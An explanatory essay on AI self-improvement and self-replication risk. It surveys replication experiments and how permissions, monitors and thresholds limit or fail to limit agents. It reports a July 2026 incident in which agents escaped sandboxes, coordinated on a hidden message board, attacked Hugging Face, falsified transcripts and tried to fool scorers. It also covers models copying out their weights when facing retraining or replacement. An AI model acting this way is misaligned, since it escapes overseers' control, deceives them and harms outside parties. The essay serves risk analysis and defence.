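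Locking a safeguard works best when the scaffold enforces it whatever the model produces, as with a stop command or a permission check. Locking does much less for refusals, which depend on the weights and everything in the prompt. Even if an operator locks the weights and the safety rules, the agent could refuse less often as its notes pile up, so somebody has to test how each new version of the agent behaves.

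Operators are more likely to notice a gradual loss of safety if they compare each version with the original, rather than only with the one before. Suppose that an agent refuses 90% of 160 harmful requests. The standard error of that figure is about 2.4 percentage points, so a loss of one point per round would be too small to detect between consecutive versions. After ten rounds, a loss of ten points from the original would be fairly obvious. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a system that loses 1% of its safety in every generation has lost about 40% after 50 generations.

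Some faults are not gradual, and a test can miss them completely. If each accepted change has a probability $p$ of introducing a fault that the tests don't catch, the probability of at least one such fault after $n$ changes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For instance, if one change in ten introduces a fault and the tests catch 90% of faults, then $p$ is 1%.

| Accepted changes | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
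| 7 | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 55% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

If one change in ten introduces a fault and tests catch 90% of faults, an agent that has gone through 80 changes is more likely than not to contain a fault the tests missed. Keeping that risk below 5% would require tests that catch about 99.4% of faults. The risk depends on the number of changes in the final agent's own history, so a system that tries a hundred edits and keeps seven is much less likely to contain a missed fault than one that keeps them all.

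The formula assumes that rounds are independent and that $p$ stays the same. It also counts faults that a later round removes, though the poisoned agents rarely removed theirs without a benchmark aimed at the fault. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If the tests miss one kind of mistake, the faults that get through will cluster in the agents that make it. Those agents may make it repeatedly, while others may be fine after 500 rounds. For the same average $p$, clustering makes an agent less likely to have any fault but gives each affected agent more of them. A fault can also make later ones more likely, as when a bad memory affects which new memories an agent keeps.

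Selection is a bigger problem for the calculation. A self-improving system keeps the changes that raise its score, so if skipping a security check raises the score, that fault is much more likely to survive than a random one. The seven edits that the system keeps out of a hundred are then not a representative sample, so a low average fault rate among proposed edits doesn't mean the rate is low among the edits it keeps.

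Testing every version is therefore necessary but not enough, at least when the agent is optimising against those tests. A second, hidden test that misses different problems would help a lot. If it caught 90% of what the first one missed, $p$ would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk after 80 changes from 55% to under 8%. Three copies of one model don't provide this, because they are likely to miss the same problems. Mao and colleagues propose checking a saved skill twice, once when the agent writes it and again when a later task calls for it, which makes sense because a procedure can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

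Operators should also keep old versions so that they can undo a bad change. Knowing how far back to go is difficult, since a fault that nobody noticed for 30 rounds may be in most of the saved copies.

People could provide a check that doesn't share the model's blind spots. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-evolution. The supervisors in those experiments were simulated, though, and human supervisors get bored, particularly when they have to review dozens of small edits to routine tools.

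## Systems that copy themselves

Operators can undo a bad change only on machines they control. If an agent has set up a working copy of itself on a machine outside their control, restoring the original doesn't affect the copy.

### What a copy adds

In ordinary use, a language model can't read its own weights, so it can't reproduce them from memory. But *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that an agent with access to the right folder can copy the file that holds its weights and start a new instance. The agent doesn't have to understand the file's contents and needs only read access, so a developer who stops a system from changing its weights hasn't necessarily stopped it from copying them.

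When an AI system copies itself, the copy has the same abilities and faults as the original. Two copies sharing the same chips would each run at roughly half speed, so they would get more done in total only if the new copy had its own hardware.

Copying the weights perfectly doesn't lead to evolution, because every copy is the same. Variants could accumulate if the copies then changed, for example by editing their notes or scaffolds and passing the edited files on. Suppose one version of a scaffold limits how many copies an agent may start, and agents with this version double in number every week, while agents without the limit triple. Starting from one of each, after five weeks there would be 32 agents with the limit and 243 without it, even if no agent was trying to remove the limit.

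*Self-Replicating Language Models* also explores a more radical method, in which a model produces a program that trains its offspring from scratch. The tests used tiny models with at most about 1.2 million parameters. The method would be far harder to use with a full-sized model, because the offspring would have to relearn everything its parent knew and avoid model collapse.

Copies also make a system harder to stop or correct, because its operators have to find every copy, and any they miss can make more. If they have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have only about a 0.6% chance of finding all of a hundred.

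### The scaffold or the weights

A copied scaffold is only a few small files, but it still depends on the provider to run the model. A copy that includes the weights can run without the provider, though the agent needs access to the weights, much more storage and a suitable chip.

The strongest commercial models can't currently copy themselves because their weights are on guarded servers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) therefore had Claude and GPT models install a different model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. This tests most of the skills that self-replication requires, but it produces a Qwen agent rather than a copy of the original model. A Claude model trying to preserve its own goals would have to assess whether Qwen had the same goals, which is the worry Salib raises about successors.

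### Four abilities

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested four simple agents on twelve tasks relevant to what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the problem up more finely in RepliBench, a 2025 set of 86 tasks. They separate four abilities:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
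- getting the model's weights out of the place where its developer keeps them
- setting up a working copy on new machines
- persisting there for a long time

Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many parts of it and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

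This is less impressive than it might appear. If attempts are independent, an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten corresponds to a chance of only 6.7% on a single attempt, because

$$1-(1-0.067)^{10} \approx 0.5$$

A system that succeeded at each of the four abilities half the time would succeed at all four in a row about 6% of the time. At 6.7% each, it would do so about once in 50,000 attempts. The real chance would be higher for an agent that notices a failed step and repeats it, but lower if an early step left problems that made a later one harder, which testing each ability separately can't show.

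In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 failed most often at the last step. Of the runs it didn't refuse, it copied the weights in 86% and started the software to run them in 70%, but only 16% ended with a copy that answered questions.

### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already announced in December 2024 that AI agents had fully copied themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes the agents, which the researchers built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They first used two computers on a local network, and the agent on one set up a working copy of itself on the other. For security, they then moved to a single isolated machine with eight high-end graphics chips, enough to run the original and the copy at the same time.

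According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, the Llama agent copied itself in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. The 95% intervals are about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen, so it is uncertain which model copies itself more reliably. In some scenarios the agent learned of a coming shutdown and copied itself to survive, and in others the copy made further copies.

The researchers called self-replication without human help an early warning sign of rogue AI. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* answers "Yes and no" to whether the result should cause concern. It points to statistical gaps and notes that the agents made their copies on a separate file system. Such a copy may still be on the same machine as the original, in which case it is no harder to shut down.

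The agents also had a lot of help, since the researchers supplied the hardware and the scaffold, and the weights were already available. The experiment mainly tested RepliBench's third ability, setting up a working copy. But it did show that models well below the best of their time had this ability, so it was no longer reasonable to rely on its absence as a safeguard.

In a 2025 follow-up study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan tested 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 70% of its trials, again with direct access to the target machine.

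### Copying without an instruction

A system that can copy itself may not do so unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), the main study of whether systems do, gave agents work on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of programs as needed. It measured how often agents made more copies than they needed and how many extra copies they made. Over half of the 21 models showed a pronounced tendency to replicate without restraint under operational pressure.

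*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes similar tests. An agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In a newer version, an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to reclaim resources. The agent can respond by starting more copies of itself.

In such a test, nobody tells the agent to replicate, but its job gives it a reason to and its tools make it easy. Staff can see and delete excess copies on the company's own cluster, so this is closer to overspending than to escape. It could still become a problem, because keeping a service running is an ordinary job for an agent, and a busy operator may not notice twenty unnecessary copies among hundreds of useful ones.

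Air and colleagues cite stronger evidence from tests in which models faced specific threats. In one, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced.

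Copying seems to be rare without such a trigger. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its tests of that ability had risen from 5% to 60% since 2023. Current models apparently need an instruction or a strong situational reason to copy themselves. That is reassuring about systems acting on their own initiative, but a person could still give the instruction.

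Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules about autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once required stricter safeguards for models with this ability, but the company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

### Breaking in first

In experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the agent had to break into another computer before it could copy anything there, a step the Fudan team had skipped. The computer ran a simple web application with one planted security flaw and no defences. In a prompt, the researchers named the target and told the agent to get in, copy the model and scaffold, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

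| Model | What it copied | Runs refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
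| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 took nine months and is far too large to be chance. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen3.6-27B, both at 33%, is less informative because GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model than the one Qwen3.6-27B copied, and the two ran in different scaffolds. The Qwen agents could also hand the copying to a second agent with an empty context, which the GPT and Claude agents couldn't do.

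Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their main figures because they want to know what the models can do. This makes sense for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. For a hosted model, the rate over all runs, including refusals, is closer to what a user would see.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many of the failures occurred because the model ran out of context or the transfer took too long. A better scaffold could probably prevent some of these failures without any improvement in the model.

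Air and colleagues then let copies make copies. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had set up and used that state to attack the next target. Excluding refusals, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one attempt per step, the whole chain would succeed about one time in a thousand. The weights were the same at every step, so the model itself had not deteriorated, but the targets differed and each copy had to work with the setup the previous copy had left.

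In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. A person started the first agent with one prompt, and nobody intervened after that. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment. They had prepared all four machines and made each next target available under the same name, so the run didn't test whether an agent could find suitable machines on the internet.

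### A week on a network of 33 machines

The University of Toronto experiment tested persistence over a longer period. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws can halt it. Their worm worked out how to attack each machine using an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one high-end graphics chip.

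They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations.

Single attempts to gain control succeeded only 44% of the time. The worm still did well because copies kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to control, and shared what they had learned. Copying made the group more effective, although no copy was more capable than the first.

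The 61.8% figure mostly concerns copies of the scaffold. To run several experiments at once, Guan and colleagues served the model from a shared pool of graphics chips, so new copies in the main runs didn't have to install their own weights. In a separate test, installing the weights worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Most of the 33 machines had no suitable chip anyway, so copies on them were designed to send their requests to copies that had one.

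The agent also had specially written tools for copying itself, and with them it turned 88% of the machines it controlled into working copies. Without the tools, it kept making errors when it tried to set up the necessary software. The language model was still useful when an installation failed in a way the tools couldn't handle.

Several times, an agent rewrote its own code after failing to break in or copy itself. Guan and colleagues therefore couldn't trust the worm's logs and checked the machines directly. They don't report that the edits made later copies better at spreading. But the agent copies its code when it replicates, so a useful edit could in principle spread with it, and copying and self-modification would then reinforce each other.

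In newer experiments at Fudan, Pan also found that, with a little prompting, agents would break into remote computers and copy themselves there to get more resources. He doesn't think the results prove that copies will soon spread out of control.

### Ovens and television boxes

The most recent evidence comes from tests on much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic with small models on household devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

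Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the simplification included removing some security steps.

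In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. They estimated that a population of such copies would take days to double, which is slow for malware, but there would be no central server that someone could switch off. Devices such as smart ovens are also poorly suited to AI research, so even a large population of these copies might be a nuisance to remove but do little to bring about an intelligence explosion.

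### Outside the laboratory

There is no publicly documented case of a language model copying its own weights onto outside machines without permission, except in tests. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026, but nobody has reported that they copied their weights there.

Whether copies would multiply outside a test depends on how many suitable machines each copy gets to attack before somebody removes it. If that number is $n$ and each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing a working copy, the average copy leaves

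$$R = np$$

copies behind. The population grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it stays below. At the 19% success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a copy would need six suitable targets, since $6 \times 0.19 = 1.14$. At 6% it would need seventeen, and at 81% only two.

$n$ is probably limited more by a shortage of suitable targets than by time. Each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour could make 240 in that time. But a target has to be reachable and vulnerable and have enough memory on its graphics chips, and only a small share of internet servers have such chips. Air and colleagues think finding these machines is likely the main bottleneck.

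The success rate would also be lower. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, with no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection. The Palisade targets kept login details where real applications rarely keep them. These experiments were good tests of whether an agent can carry out the whole process, but we can't infer $p$ or $n$ on the open internet from them.

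Guan and colleagues reply that most real attacks use known flaws and careless settings, which are common. Their worm could also use security warnings published after its model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws described in such warnings. This matters because organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch. Still, the worm's growth was roughly linear before it slowed, and it took about five days to reach half of a network in which every machine was vulnerable, so defenders would have had time to react.

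A system acting alone would also need money. Renting one A100, the chip on which Qwen3.6-27B ran, costs $1–2 an hour, and renting the two H100 chips for the 122-billion-parameter model costs $5–8 an hour. Running one copy of the smaller model would cost roughly $730–1,460 a month, and running a hundred would cost up to $146,000 a month. The system would have to earn or steal that money, and investigators could use its payments to find the copies.

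Copies on stolen hardware avoid the computing bill, as the Toronto worm was meant to show, but they can be noticed in other ways. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it requires a large transfer, and a graphics chip that suddenly runs around the clock is easy to notice if anyone is watching. In a company that runs AI models every day, though, large transfers and busy chips are normal.

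The hardware objection gets weaker as small models improve. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is below the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI uses for models on consumer graphics cards, though it would probably need compressing to fit. The objection is stronger for the most capable models, which may need specialised equipment and whose weights an agent would first have to steal. A powerful system could install a smaller model instead, as Opus 4.6 did, but the system that carried on would then be less capable.

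An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a leading model moving around the internet on its own. That seems right for now, because a criminal can supply what current models most often lack by providing a motive, choosing an open-weight model that won't refuse, and writing the tools for copying. Guan and colleagues built limits on spreading into their prototype, but a criminal might leave such limits out and would then have no reliable way to recall the copies.

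## Whether outside limits hold

The most practical objection to the argument for danger is that, contrary to the sixth premise, outside limits would stop a self-improving system in time. The objection is based on the fact that an AI system runs on somebody's machines, even when it modifies itself.

A language model can act only through its scaffold, and the weights of the leading commercial models sit on guarded servers. Training a better model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and somebody would notice an unauthorized job of that size. When training ends, a person decides whether the new model replaces the old one. A system trying to improve itself in secret would have to get past all of these obstacles.

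### Physics and permissions

Some of the obstacles come from physics and cost. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, and persuading or deceiving people won't make it faster. Other obstacles are permissions, which are software settings or human decisions. A permission can fail because a programmer made a mistake or because the system deceived somebody.

| Limit | What enforces it | How a system might get past it |
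|---|---|---|
| Number and speed of chips | Physics and money | Obtain more chips, or find a method that needs fewer |
| Isolation from the internet | Software settings | Find a flaw or a careless setting |
| Guarded weights | Accounts and passwords | Use the account of someone who has access |
| A quota of computing time | Software settings | Raise the quota, or share the work with other agents |
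| Human approval | The reviewer's judgement | Mislead the reviewer, or submit more than anyone can check |

A limit that looks physical is often a permission. A large developer already has the chips for a training run, so whether an agent can use them depends on what its account is permitted to do. Similarly, suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and its servers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing the weights would take 100 days, which gives the security staff plenty of time to respond. That delay is certain if the cable can't carry more data, but if the cap is set in a settings file, an agent with an administrator's account could remove it and perhaps finish within hours.

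The need for compute also protects much better against some kinds of self-modification than others. It is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model in secret. But Fan and colleagues edited a model's weights directly in a few hours on a single chip, and editing a scaffold takes about as much computing as editing any other file, so neither would noticeably increase electricity use.

### The July 2026 incident

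OpenAI's permissions failed on a large scale in July 2026, while the company was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was meant to have no internet connection and no way to contact the other agents. The agents could install software from an internal package server, which was meant to connect to the internet only to download packages.

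The agents found ways to send other requests to the internet through the package server, and they also turned the server into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed events up to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the attacking agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

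The agents apparently wanted a passing score. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the correct answer without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company's systems.

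Agents also began working their way into OpenAI's own network on 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster, the group of machines that supported the virtual computers. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of 19 July, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

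Nobody has reported that any of these agents altered its own weights, but an agent that cheats successfully during training can influence the weights of later versions without write access to anything. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training process reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar tricks in July.

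Changing evaluation settings could have a similar effect. An improvement loop keeps the versions that score well, so an agent that controls the scoring can influence which version comes next. The five agents were taking a test that did not select a successor, but a laboratory that lets agents run its experiments would rely on the same kind of permission to protect its scores.

### What failed

All the limits that failed in July were permissions, and most of them failed because of mistakes. The package server had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests.

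The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, some of the recorded commands differed from the ones the agent had run. The falsifications were small. In the cases the investigators saw, agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, never a person, but people rely on the same transcripts when they investigate an incident.

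One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A rule that agents must wait for approval fails if they accept it from one another. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined.

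The limits on cost held better. All this activity depended on runs that OpenAI was paying for. The attack on Hugging Face had slowed by the morning of 12 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of its main coordinators. The remaining agents also hadn't found what they were looking for.

However, a budget for each agent is a weak limit on a group. If 1,200 agents can pool their work, their total budget is what matters. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, and passed what they learned to agents that could still use it. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have achieved some of the results alone.

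The problem affects more than one developer. OpenAI has also described a routine security test that the AI Security Institute started on 25 July. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 19 events. OpenAI attributes two of these to its own model and the other 17 to a model or models from another laboratory. The test ran on simulated networks, where agents could do much less harm.

### How much people can check

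People had several chances to stop the July incident early. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 5 July, the security staff opened an investigation after the agents' heavy use crashed the package server. They removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. But the people leading the response didn't realise the agents had built a message board or how much the agents' communication mattered, so they closed the security holes they knew about and the tests resumed. The rebuilt server was in use by 8 July, and agents had a new message board on it the same day.

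Better communication between teams might have been enough in this case, but the amount of material is a harder problem. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all. Many of the messages were also in a compressed jargon that nobody could follow in 30 seconds.

The same problem affects ordinary work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that human review had become a bottleneck because its models now write most of its code. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check a change properly. That is enough time for 18 changes. If agents submit eight times as many, the reviewer has two and a half minutes for each. The company can let the changes queue up, so that human review limits the speed of the loop. Or it can let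 the reviewer hurry, and then a person still approves every change but no longer checks each one properly. A company racing its competitors will find it hard to let changes wait.

Models can do some of the reading. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. A serious alert pages the staff, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a monitor wrongly raised such an alert for 1% of 20,000 agents, checking the 200 false alarms could take staff up to 100 hours. They would have to pause a lot of harmless work or make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

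This makes the limit work faster, but the limit then also depends on another AI system and on the agents writing down what they are doing. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### The lines that developers and others have drawn

Developers have also promised to take extra precautions once AI contributes enough to its own development. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", defined as a doubling of the usual pace. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. METR thinks the company may already have done so. It estimates a 1.9-fold speedup, with an uncertainty range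 that extends well past 2.

OpenAI set its thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind set comparable ones in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A group of scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed a simpler rule that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance."

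| Who drew the line | Where it is | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Mainly a published case that the company is managing the risk, with no automatic halt |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automatic, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
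| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on better AI | Stricter security for the weights, and a safety review before large-scale use inside the company |
| Beijing scientists | A system copies or improves itself without human approval | Nothing, unless a government or company adopts the rule |

Most of the company thresholds concern how fast research goes or how much of it AI can do, so they apply to the laboratory's whole improvement loop. A coding agent that deleted a permission check from its own settings wouldn't cross any of them. It also takes a long time to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's two tests for "Critical" requires several months of very fast progress. By then, the models that the safeguards are for would already be in use.

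The companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own lines. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, within weeks of its warning to investors. Jasmine Sun reports in a *New York Times* essay, quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), that some employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself. He may be right, but a threshold is a weak limit if the company that would lose most by stopping decides what to do on reaching it.

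The Beijing rule covers a single agent's changes to itself, but it is hard to apply to small changes. Claude Code writes notes for its own later use by default, and few people would want to approve every note. If installing the program counts as approval, the rule allows almost anything. The rule makes more sense for rare and important steps, such as deploying new weights or starting a copy on an outside machine. A person could review those carefully, and an operator could block them by default.

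Governments may also add limits. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting the state "cap" recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown if a catastrophe is imminent. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. In Congress, a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats recursive self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk, and a growing number of members want to ban the practice.

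Another proposal is to slow self-improvement by limiting the share of compute a company can spend on research and development. Compute is a physical quantity, so an inspector could measure it without judging how capable a model is. But the limit would still depend on the company reporting honestly which jobs were research.

### Whether the limits are enough

OpenAI kept the ability to switch its agents off throughout the July incident. After an alert on 19 July led staff to the unusual activity, they stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights, and the company paused some of its training. The incident wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining it. People who think outside limits are sufficient can add that OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and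 scaffold it uses for public ChatGPT can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The figure for the monitors is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned about this incident. The comparison with ChatGPT is more convincing, but it is also a reason for concern. An AI system that helps to build its successor works inside the company, near the training code and the weights, where OpenAI's protections were weaker than in the product it sells to the public. Developers have to find out what a model can do without its safeguards, so they will keep running capable models under reduced protection. The isolation around those tests has to be better than it was in July.

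The agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Their transcripts often included written reasoning that openly described what they were doing. A more capable system with a reason to avoid correction could use the same access more covertly. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

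A system that can modify itself would still need a great deal of compute to train a much better model, and at a well-run company somebody would probably notice. A secret intelligence explosion is therefore the least likely way for outside limits to fail. An agent needs far less compute to weaken a monitor, change how a test is scored or copy a password for later use, and only permissions prevent it from doing these things. In July, eight days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert at OpenAI, and for the last six days the agents had administrator rights on the package server.
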